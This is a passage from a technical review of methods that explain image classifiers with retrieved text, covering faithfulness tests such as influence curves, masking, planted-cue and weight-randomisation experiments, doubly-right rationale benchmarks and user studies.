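| ResNet-18, insertion | −0.007 | −0.009 | 0.016 | 0.087 |
| ResNet-18, deletion | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, insertion | −0.073 | −0.083 | −0.074 | 0.110 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, deletion | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.130 | 0.397 |

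FaithTrace again leads for every classifier. This time its lead doesn't follow by definition, but the test still moves z along the directions FaithTrace used to choose its phrases. On insertion, Text-To-Concept scores below the random-phrase baseline for four of the five classifiers, and TEXTER does for two.

The random phrases also show that a positive deletion value is weak evidence by itself. For DINO ViT-S/8, confidence falls when z moves towards a random phrase and falls further when z moves away from it. Deletion values are usually positive whatever the phrase, because a large step in almost any direction can bring some other class closer, and a nearly certain classifier's confidence has far more room to fall than to rise. For the jay labelled as a little blue heron, "bird in motion" has a slightly negative directional score but a deletion sum of 0.775, compared with 1.029 for FaithTrace's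 "wetland habitat". Their insertion sums differ much more, at 0.032 and 0.371 respectively.

The directional score and the influence curves can also disagree. For a picture of a bulbul, a songbird, Text-To-Concept returns "pointed crest" and TEXTER returns "perching bird":

| Phrase | Directional score | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed crest | −0.443 | 0.027 | 0.044 |
| Perching bird | 0.806 | 0.024 | 0.030 |

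"Perching bird" is far better by the directional score, but "pointed crest" is slightly better by both curves. Moving towards "pointed crest" lowers the bulbul's logit but lowers those of its competitors even more, so the bulbul's lead grows. "Perching bird" raises the bulbul's logit without adding much to its lead, presumably because many other birds in ImageNet also perch.

### Why random phrases lower the logit

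The random picks come from pools in which nearly every phrase is a reason for the predicted class, yet 62% to 86% of these picks lower that class's logit. Something must push the scores down systematically, because phrases that were merely irrelevant to the classifier should raise the logit about as often as they lower it. The result alone therefore doesn't show that language models are poor at predicting what classifiers use.

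FaithTrace's own formula is one likely cause. With a linear head, the sign of the directional score is the sign of

q · t̂ − s(q · ĥ)

where q · t̂ measures how well the phrase fits the class, q · ĥ how well the picture does, and s is the phrase's matching score. For the predicted class, q · ĥ is probably positive. CLIP's matching scores are almost always positive too, so the second term counts against nearly every phrase.

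Suppose q · ĥ is 1 and a phrase is unrelated to the class, so q · t̂ is 0. With a matching score of 0.15, the result is −0.15. As with the seeds in the brambling example, moving the features towards one phrase moves them away from the rest of the picture, on which the classifier based its choice of class.

The modality gap may add to this. All text vectors share a component that image vectors lack, so every phrase's direction points partly out of the region where image vectors lie. Logits for all classes could fall there, because the classifier was not trained on such features.

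The influence curves fit this explanation. Adding insertion and deletion gives p_c(z + αv) − p_c(z − αv), which compares moving towards a phrase with moving the same distance away from it. For random phrases and ResNet-18, the sum is −0.007 + 0.046 = 0.039, and it is also positive for the other four classifiers. So on average, moving towards a random phrase from the pool leaves the predicted class with a higher probability than moving away from it. The phrases seem to favour the class relative to its competitors, even though most of them lower its logit.

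It is therefore better to compare a phrase's directional score with the scores of phrases from the pools of unrelated classes, such as "steering wheel" for a brambling, than with zero. If those phrases scored about −0.2 on average, a score of −0.05 would be mild evidence for the phrase.

### Covering part of the picture

All the tests so far that use the classifier's features depend on a text-to-image generator or on the aligner. If the aligner confuses wetlands with blue plumage, "wetland habitat" will get a high directional score and a good influence curve, because both use the same wrong direction. Tests that alter the image itself avoid this problem. For example, if a bird's beak is given as the reason for its classification, one can cover the beak and run the classifier again.

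*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dusek, 2024) had people cover the parts of each image that the explanation referred to, then measured how often the prediction changed and by how much. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) automated this test for chest X-rays. CheXagent, a medical VLM, drew boxes around whatever the explanation mentioned, and a program covered them.

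WeNLEX generates explanations rather than retrieving them, and is trained on only five human-written explanations per diagnosis. Its training uses a measure similar to the feature cosine. A small network turns each explanation into an image, and the training loss penalises differences between the classifier's features for that image and for the original X-ray. A second loss requires the generated image to get the same diagnosis as the original.

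Rio-Torto and colleagues compared WeNLEX with a generator trained on one human-written explanation per picture and diagnosis. They call this kind of generator plausible but unfaithful. Covering the image regions mentioned in its explanations changed the classifier's prediction in 97.63% of cases, compared with 91.48% for WeNLEX with an existing classifier and 95.65% for a version of WeNLEX that also trains the classifier. If masking measured faithfulness, the generator they call unfaithful would be the most faithful of the three. The comparison isn't exact because the three systems use different classifiers.

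Comparing WeNLEX with and without its two faithfulness losses on the same classifier is a cleaner test. The rate was 91.95% without the losses and 91.48% with them, a difference of about five explanations out of 1,038, which is well within chance. The average change in the classifier's output was slightly higher with the losses, at 0.333 compared with 0.319. Either the losses have almost no effect on faithfulness, or masking can't measure faithfulness here.

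Masking is probably too crude a test for these X-rays. The existing classifier has an AUC of only 65% (guessing gives 50%), so many of its predictions may be easy to change. An X-ray with a blank box is also unlike anything in the training data. Over 90% of predictions change whichever explanation is used, yet the main comparison lacks the obvious control of covering boxes of the same size in random places.

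The FaithTrace paper raises a different objection, that a mask can't distinguish "snake body" from "scaly texture" because both phrases refer to almost the same pixels. A mask also can't test features that have no single location, such as relations between parts, a red glow over the whole picture, or a missing crest. This objection is correct and limits the test, but masking can still show that a classifier ignored the cushions, even if it can't show which property of the cat mattered.

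Yamauchi and colleagues used a finer version of the test for TEXTER. They located each phrase in the photograph with CLIPSeg, a model that scores each part of a picture by how well it fits a text. The insertion test starts with a blank image and adds regions of the photograph in order of how well they fit the phrase, best first. The deletion test starts with the complete photograph and removes regions in the same order. The researchers record the classifier's score for the class at every stage and compute the area under the curve. A phrase that names an important region should give a large area for insertion and a small one for deletion.

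| Classifier | Insertion: random | Insertion: Text-To-Concept | Insertion: TEXTER | Deletion: random | Deletion: Text-To-Concept | Deletion: TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.508 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.549 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.288 |
| ViT | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.270 |
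| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432 | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.293 |

TEXTER scores best in every row, and the classifier's response to real pixels determines the score. This is the strongest evidence for TEXTER among the published comparisons. The results also suggest that the regions Text-To-Concept's phrases refer to are no more important than those random phrases refer to.

The test used the 100 PASCAL VOC photographs, so a method can outscore others just by choosing phrases about the right object. On ImageNet pictures, which usually show one large object, most phrases in a pool refer to that object, and the differences between methods would probably shrink. Yamauchi and colleagues also note that the test may not distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern".

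Editing one property of an image while leaving the rest unchanged would distinguish between such phrases. To test "scaly texture", one could smooth the snake's skin and keep its outline. Kim and colleagues made a similar edit when they changed the background behind a hippopotamus, but only for one picture. Editing takes more work than masking, and one must check that each edit changed nothing else.

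### Tests with a known answer

Masks and edits still leave the true reason for a prediction unknown. A researcher can instead plant a reason, for example by adding a watermark to nearly all the volcano photographs in a training set and to almost no others. The classifier will probably rely on the watermark, and changing the watermark on test pictures can confirm this. If it does, a faithful method should mention the watermark.

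Two methods that use the classifier's weights have been tested this way. TextCAM named the right property for heads trained on either shape or colour, and TextCAVs listed medical devices for a classifier trained on X-rays in which devices were correlated with collapsed lungs. The papers on FaithTrace and TEXTER and the one by Sammani and Deligiannis report no such test. The researchers inferred their examples of shortcuts, such as the heron's wetland or the glowing jellyfish, from the explanations themselves.

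A second kind of test replaces the classifier's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the classifier learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

For retrieved text, the result depends on which weights one randomises. Text-To-Concept does not use the classification head, so randomising the head leaves its phrases unchanged and it fails the test. TEXTER and FaithTrace use the head, so their phrases should change. But the new phrases would still come from a pool written for the class, so a user who saw "orange plumage" replaced by "streaked back" might find both convincing and not suspect that one came from a random head.

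Randomising the encoder also requires refitting the aligner to the random encoder's features. With the old aligner, the output would be meaningless, and any method would pass simply because its text had changed. The random features will still contain some information about colours and patterns, since even random filters respond differently to different pictures. If Text-To-Concept can still describe the picture from these features, that would show how much of its output comes from the picture and CLIP rather than from the classifier's training.

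Neither the TEXTER paper nor the FaithTrace paper reports randomising the classifier. Sammani and Deligiannis include a random baseline, but it randomises their text-to-weights map and leaves the classifier intact. Accuracy on the held-out classes is 0.20% with the random map and 33.28% with the trained one, which shows that the map learned something.

Failing the randomisation test is conclusive evidence that a method is unfaithful to the classifier, but passing it isn't strong evidence of faithfulness. A method that chose phrases by the last digits of the classifier's weights would pass, because randomising the weights changes those digits. For most of these methods, the test would take little computing time.

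### An experiment with two planted cues

The most informative test would hold the picture and the label fixed and change only the reason for the prediction. A method that merely describes the picture would then have to give the same answer every time. Here is one way to do it, using two planted cues, a red border around the picture and a meaningless line of white lettering at the bottom:

1. Choose 20 ImageNet classes, with "brambling" as the target, and set aside 300 brambling photographs for testing.
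2. Train three copies of the same ResNet-50 on the remaining photographs. For the border classifier, put the border on 95% of the bramblings and 5% of every other class, and the lettering on 9.5% of every class. For the lettering classifier, swap the two cues. For the neutral classifier, put each cue on 9.5% of every class.
3. Measure what each classifier uses. Run the test photographs with and without each cue, and record the change in the brambling logit. Continue only if the border matters greatly to the border classifier and hardly at all to the other two, and likewise for the lettering.
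4. Add both cues to all the test photographs, and keep those that all three classifiers label "brambling".
5. Fit an aligner for each classifier, adding each cue to a random half of the pictures used for fitting. Otherwise the aligner might never learn to represent a border.
6. Build one pool for each photograph and use it for all three classifiers. It contains the usual 130 phrases, three for the border (such as "red border" and "red frame"), three for the lettering, and three for a cue that appears nowhere, such as a green circle.
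7. Run each method and count how often its top three phrases include one for the border and one for the lettering.

With equal class sizes, each cue appears on 9.5% of the training pictures in each of the three sets, because (0.95 + 19 × 0.05)/20 = 0.095. The sets therefore differ only in whether a cue predicts the class.

The result for the border is how often the method names the border for the border classifier minus how often it does so for the neutral one, in percentage points. The same calculation applies to the lettering. Three phrases chosen at random from the 139 include a border phrase about 6.4% of the time for either classifier, so random selection gives a difference of about zero. A large VLM that receives only the picture and the label would also get about zero, however well it describes the border.

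Text-To-Concept could score above zero, since training may make the border classifier's encoder represent borders more strongly. To rule this out, one could freeze the encoder and train only the heads, one for each of the three classifiers. Text-To-Concept would then give identical outputs for all three.

FaithTrace also needs to be tested on pictures of bramblings without a border. The border classifier will probably still recognise some of them, and a border can't have contributed to those decisions. FaithTrace may name the border anyway, because the directional score depends so little on the picture. Counting these cases would measure how often FaithTrace reports what would raise the logit instead of what produced it.

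If a method fails, the same data can show which step caused the failure. The first check is whether "red border" scores higher for bordered pictures than for unbordered ones with CLIP's own image vectors. If it doesn't, the problem is in CLIP. The second check makes the same comparison with the aligned features. If the phrase passes the first check but fails this one, the problem is in the alignment. If it passes both but the method still doesn't return it for the border classifier, the problem is in the rule that selects phrases.

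The randomisation test would fit into the same set-up. It would replace the border classifier's weight vector for "brambling" with a random vector of the same length, keep the pool unchanged, and count how many of the top three phrases stay the same. Two unrelated selections would share only 0.065 phrases on average (3 × 3/139).

The experiment should cover several target classes and repeated training runs, since one classifier might learn a cue in an unusual way. A red border is much easier to name than most shortcuts in real data, so passing would be only a minimum requirement. A final test without the six cue phrases in the pool would be closer to ordinary use, where nobody has thought to list the shortcut. Every method would then give a wrong answer, and the test would show whether its scores were low enough to warn the user.

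## Tests of whether the text is true of the image and helps people

The planted-cue experiment would test only whether a method names what a classifier used. Readers usually also want an explanation to describe something that is in the picture and to help them with a task, such as noticing a wrong prediction. Truth is much easier to measure than faithfulness to the classifier, because a person can check a phrase against a picture without knowing anything about the classifier.

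### Right category, right rationale

Mao, Teotia and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, built a benchmark that gives credit only if a model gets both the category and the reason right. They call the reason a rationale. Each prediction has one of four outcomes:

- RR: right category, right rationale
- RW: right category, wrong rationale
- WR: wrong category, right rationale
- WW: wrong category, wrong rationale

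For one picture of a castle, CLIP's top-ranked sentence gave "a wading bird" as the reason, when the right rationale was "a moat". This is an RW error, meaning the label is right but the rationale is wrong.

Nobody had to write these rationales by hand:

1. GPT-3 lists visual features that distinguish each category in a photo, such as "a crater at the top" for a volcano.
2. A program searches Google Images for the category and the feature together, and retrieves the top 50 pictures for each query.
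3. After the removal of duplicates and incorrect pictures, each remaining picture gets the category and feature from its query as labels.

Mao and colleagues did this for the category names of six well-known datasets and marked the new versions with a plus sign. CIFAR-10+ has 10 categories and 2,201 pictures, while ImageNet+ has 1,000 categories and 271,016 pictures. Twenty people checked 200 of the pictures and on average judged 86.2% of the labels correct. Even a perfect model would therefore probably score below 100%.

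In the test, CLIP ranks sentences of the form "This is a photo of [category] because there is [rationale]" for all combinations of category and rationale. The most common category among the top five sentences is the prediction. The rationale counts as right if the labelled one appears in those five. These are the percentages for the largest CLIP model in the comparison:

| Dataset | Category right | Both right | Rationale right, given a right category |
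|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 87.1 | 42.6 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100+ | 70.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Food101+ | 75.8 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Caltech101+ | 72.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| SUN+ (scenes) | 25.2 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet+ | 50.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The last column is RR/(RR + RW). Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) call this ratio prediction trustworthiness in *Toward Low-Latency Vision-Language Models with Doubly-Correct Predictions in Egocentric Visual Understanding*.

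### What the low scores mean

Each ImageNet+ picture has only one labelled rationale, so a phrase about another visible feature counts as wrong unless the labelled one is also in the top five. These results therefore don't show that 99% of CLIP's reasons are false. Pairing each of the 1,000 categories with each of the 5,810 rationales also produces 5.8 million sentences, most of them absurd. CLIP tends to score a phrase as a sum of its words, so the word "castle" alone can raise the score of a sentence about a wading bird.

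A simple program could do much better than CLIP without looking for the rationale, by taking CLIP's category and listing five of that category's six or seven rationales at random. When the category is right, the list would include the right rationale at least 70% of the time. CLIP's category accuracy is 50.7%, so the program would get both right for more than 35% of the ImageNet+ pictures, compared with CLIP's 0.7%. Any comparison on this benchmark should include such a baseline, because a model can score well just by listing features that usually go with the category.

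Mao and colleagues improved CLIP's scores with a "why prompt", a set of extra vectors that the image encoder receives along with the picture. Training adjusts only these vectors, to bring each picture closer to the sentence with its category and rationale. The share of pictures with both category and rationale right rose from 42.6% to 70.8% on CIFAR-10+, and from 0.7% to 3.6% on ImageNet+ with a smaller CLIP model. On SUN+ it rose from 0.9% to 6.7%, but category accuracy fell from 25.2% to 15.0%.

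For a picture of a volcano, CLIP's original top three rationales were all about green vegetation. With the why prompt, they were a cone-shaped mountain, smoke or steam from the crater, and flowing lava or ash. The new list is clearly better for a volcano in general, but it may not be true of this picture, because the training encourages the model to learn the list whether or not the volcano shown is erupting.

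### Predicting the category and rationale together

Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues (2024), in *ECOR*, argue that a model should first recognise the rationale and then use it to choose the category. For a category c, a rationale r and an image I, they write

P(c, r | I) = P(r | I) · P(c | r, I)

The first factor comes from CLIP's score for "There are r in the photo", and the second comes from its score for the "because" sentence. ECOR trains the extra vectors on both sentences and returns the pairs with the highest product.

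This is less of a two-step process than it appears from the formula. Each factor is a softmax, which divides the exponential of a score by a sum over all the alternatives. For a given image, those sums are the same for every pair, so ranking pairs by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of their two CLIP scores. ECOR therefore adds a separate check of the rationale to the score that Mao and colleagues used. This should help in the wading birds case, since "castle" no longer appears in both sentences. But CLIP still compares each sentence with the whole picture, and nothing forces the category to depend on the rationale.

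These are the percentages with both right. The last column is a version that Rasekh and colleagues trained for comparison, which predicts the category and the rationale independently:

| Dataset | CLIP | Why prompt | ECOR | Independent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 42.57 | 70.82 | 65.69 | 68.86 |
| CIFAR-100+ | 6.43 | 22.27 | 29.49 | 35.39 |
| Food101+ | 5.73 | 25.25 | 30.25 | 36.81 |
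| Caltech101+ | 5.99 | 23.64 | 27.24 | 34.21 |
| SUN+ | 0.94 | 6.70 | 17.01 | 14.52 |
| ImageNet+ | 0.68 | 3.63 | 8.87 | 1.17 |

ECOR scores higher than the why prompt on five of the six datasets, and more than twice as high on the two largest. But the independent version beats ECOR on the four smaller ones. Rasekh and colleagues reasonably reject that version because it doesn't use rationales to predict categories, though the benchmark can't show whether a rationale influenced the prediction.

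A conference abstract also called *Doubly Right Object Recognition* set the stricter goal that the model should "use the right reasons", whereas the benchmark tests only whether the model can name a right reason. The abstract notes that right reasons are hard to separate from spurious correlations because both predict the outcome.

### Several rationales for each picture

Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk (2025), in *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*, addressed the problem that a picture can have true rationales besides the one listed in the benchmark. They used an object detector, under human supervision, to raise the average number of rationales per picture from one to about three. A model that predicts the right category and names two of three rationales now gets partial credit, with the picture counted as two thirds RR and one third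 RW.

Their method, CCI, also drops the "because" sentence. It adds the vectors of the chosen rationales r₁ to r_M to the image vector x and scales the sum to length 1, which gives a direction d. It then projects each category's text vector c onto the space spanned by the image and rationale vectors, and takes the dot product with d. The projection makes no difference to the score, because d already lies in that space. The score is simply

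c · d = (c · x + Σ_i c · r_i) / ‖x + Σ_i r_i‖

So a category scores well if it matches both the picture and the rationales. Unlike ECOR's formula, this one makes the category depend on the rationales. But c · r_i compares two pieces of text, so it measures how closely CLIP associates "castle" with "moat", whether or not the picture shows a moat. One wrong rationale can pull the prediction towards the wrong category.

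The results are consistent with this. Without training, CCI had an RR of 8.35% on the new version of ImageNet+, compared with 4.83% for ECOR, but its category accuracy (RR + RW) was 29.2%, compared with ECOR's 56.2%. On food, the two had similar RR (22.15% for CCI and 21.88% for ECOR), but CCI's category accuracy was 62.1%, compared with ECOR's 87.3%. ECOR had the advantage of being trained on the same categories and rationales. Even so, the paper's claim to set a new standard for classification accuracy is hard to reconcile with its own table, where CCI has lower category accuracy than ECOR on five of the six datasets.

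### A test of the word "because"

The 2025 paper also argues that CLIP's text encoder can't handle "because". By Bayes' rule, this ratio should equal 1:

P(c | x) P(r | c, x) / [P(r | x) P(c | r, x)]

The ratio was between 4.3 and 5.7 with "because" sentences at the setting that makes the probabilities most even, and about 1.01 with CCI.

The way the probabilities are normalised probably explains most of this difference. ECOR computes P(c | r, I) by dividing by a sum over all pairs of categories and rationales, whereas a real conditional probability would fix the rationale and sum over categories only. Suppose the 2025 test does the same for both conditional probabilities. With N categories, R rationales and nearly even probabilities, P(c | x) is about 1/N, P(r | x) is about 1/R, and the other two factors are both about 1/(NR). The ratio is then R/N, the number of rationales per category,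 whatever CLIP makes of the sentence. The dataset sizes that Rasekh and colleagues give in their appendix fit this closely:

| Dataset | Rationales / categories | R/N | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 version | 56 / 10 | 5.60 | 5.675 |
| CIFAR-100 version | 459 / 98 | 4.68 | 4.760 |
| Food-101 version | 393 / 90 | 4.37 | 4.455 |
| SUN version | 1,694 / 396 | 4.28 | 4.336 |

The large ratios at this setting are therefore poor evidence about how CLIP handles grammar. The conclusion may still be right, since CLIP generally handles word order badly.

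In the ECOR paper, Rasekh and colleagues tested the word more directly by training with the sentence reversed, as in "There is a moat because this is a photo of a castle". RR fell from 29.49% to 26.34% on CIFAR-100+, but from 8.87% to 2.65% on ImageNet+. So the wording can matter, at least after training. But the reversal also moves the category to the end of the sentence, which could itself have an effect.

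### Pointing at what the text names

A phrase can be true of the picture even if the model relied on a different part of it to produce the phrase. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) tests for this in VLMs that write free text. Its benchmark has 1,000 pictures with an average of 31 marked regions each, for concepts ranging from colours to actions. For each concept, the test compares the marked region with a map of the evidence inside the model.

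Of 26 models with up to 38 billion parameters, the best put the peak of its map in the right region 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. The best result for objects and parts was 46.6%, but the best for textures, materials and shapes, which include phrases such as "scaly texture", was only 23.9%. Some failures may come from the maps, which only approximate what a model uses, and from the marked regions, most of which are existing annotations or the output of other models. Three people rated 500 of the automatic decisions about regions, and 82.6% of their ratings were positive.

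Wang and colleagues applied the four outcomes to first-person video. Their model named an action, and they counted its rationale as right if a heatmap covered the object in the person's hands. They then pruned the model, removing some of its weights to make it smaller. This lowered accuracy, but the heatmaps often still covered the object, so more of the wrong predictions came with right rationales.

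Their criterion is lenient, though. It combines the share p of the heatmap that falls on the object with the share r of the object that the heatmap covers, and gives r far more weight:

F = 101pr / (100p + r)

A heatmap counts as right if F is at least 0.5. If a heatmap marks the whole frame at full strength, r is 1 and p is the fraction of the frame that the object fills, so F reaches 0.5 for any object that fills at least about 1%. Wang and colleagues chose this weighting because missing the object is worse for a robot's operator than marking some background. But a blurry heatmap can also pass, so the finding doesn't show that the pruned models located the right evidence precisely.

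### Slender antennae on a water snake

An explanation can be true of the image or faithful to the classifier's decision without being both. The independent version of ECOR names true rationales that played no part in its choice of category. If a classifier instead bases its decision on detecting something that isn't in the image, a faithful explanation has to name that missing thing.

This may be what happened when the classifier labelled a water snake a stick insect and TEXTER explained the label with "slender antennae". If the classifier mistook twigs for an insect's limbs, as Yamauchi and colleagues think, the false phrase is informative because it points to that mistake. The benchmark of Mao and colleagues would count it as WW, the worst outcome. It would rank "slithering through vegetation" higher because that phrase fits the snake, though it can hardly be why the classifier answered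 "stick insect".

The case for "slender antennae" is weaker than it appears in the example. Real stick insects have antennae, so the neurons for that class may respond to antennae in general. Because TEXTER makes its concept image without the photograph, it might return the same phrase for many pictures with this label. Removing the twigs from the photograph and rerunning the classifier would show whether they caused the mistake.

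The skin lesion that M-CBM misdiagnosed because of "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" is a better-supported case. The lesion had no such nests, but setting the score for nests to zero corrected the diagnosis, so the score evidently caused the error, whatever it measured.

That false reason would be more useful to a dermatologist than a true one, because someone who looks for the nests and doesn't find them has good grounds to doubt the diagnosis. If the developers had trained the model to mention only what is visible, it might have named a harmless true feature instead, and the dermatologist would have had no warning. Methods should therefore select reasons for faithfulness to the classifier first, then check separately whether they are true of the image. A detector or a second VLM could check this, and a reason that mattered to the classifier but isn't visible in the image would be a signal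 to review the prediction.

### Whether the text helps people

Human ratings are the most common evidence that people find retrieved text useful, but they mostly measure how well the text fits the picture. Participants in the SpLiCE study rated words for relevance and informativeness. Workers who checked the decoded class vectors judged whether a word related to a collage, and the 20 people in the study by Mao and colleagues checked labels. None of these tasks required anyone to use an explanation. Yamauchi and colleagues compare TEXTER with Text-To-Concept using automatic scores and selected examples, which don't show whether people find the text useful either.

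Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study got better at sorting skin lesions, but not breast masses, after they saw words from the classifier. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone worked without help first. The study also measured how well people learned the medical task, not how well they understood the classifier. A participant could have learned from words such as "coarse" and "smooth" without being able to predict any of the classifier's mistakes.

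Even a rise in readers' accuracy can be misleading when they see the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier labels 100 lesions benign or malignant and gets 80 right. Without explanations, readers accept 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong, so they get 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 lesions right. If fluent explanations make every answer sound convincing and raise acceptance to 90% for right and wrong answers alike, readers get 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 right.

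Their accuracy has risen by 12 points, although the explanations did not help them tell good answers from bad ones. They now catch only 2 of the classifier's 20 errors instead of 6. If the classifier were right half the time, the same increase in trust would leave their accuracy at 50%. A study should therefore report results separately for right and wrong predictions. This matters a great deal for retrieved text, because a pool written for the predicted label supplies convincing reasons for wrong answers too.

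The 2017 heatmap study used a better question, asking which of two concepts had mattered more to the classifier. The same question would also suit tests of retrieved text on the classifiers with planted cues. Participants would see a picture with both a red border and white lettering, read three retrieved phrases, and say which cue the classifier had used. They could also predict whether the label would change if someone removed the border.

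One comparison group should see only the picture and the label, and another should see random phrases from the same pool, because even those sound sensible. A study would need nearly 400 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% correct at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if the same people judge many pictures.

In medicine, experts would need to judge separately whether the image shows the feature each phrase describes and whether that feature supports the diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues' skin classifier counted "asymmetric" towards "benign", which contradicts clinical practice. Experts giving a single quality rating would mark "asymmetric" down, even if it accurately described what the classifier had learned and was the word a hospital most needed to see.
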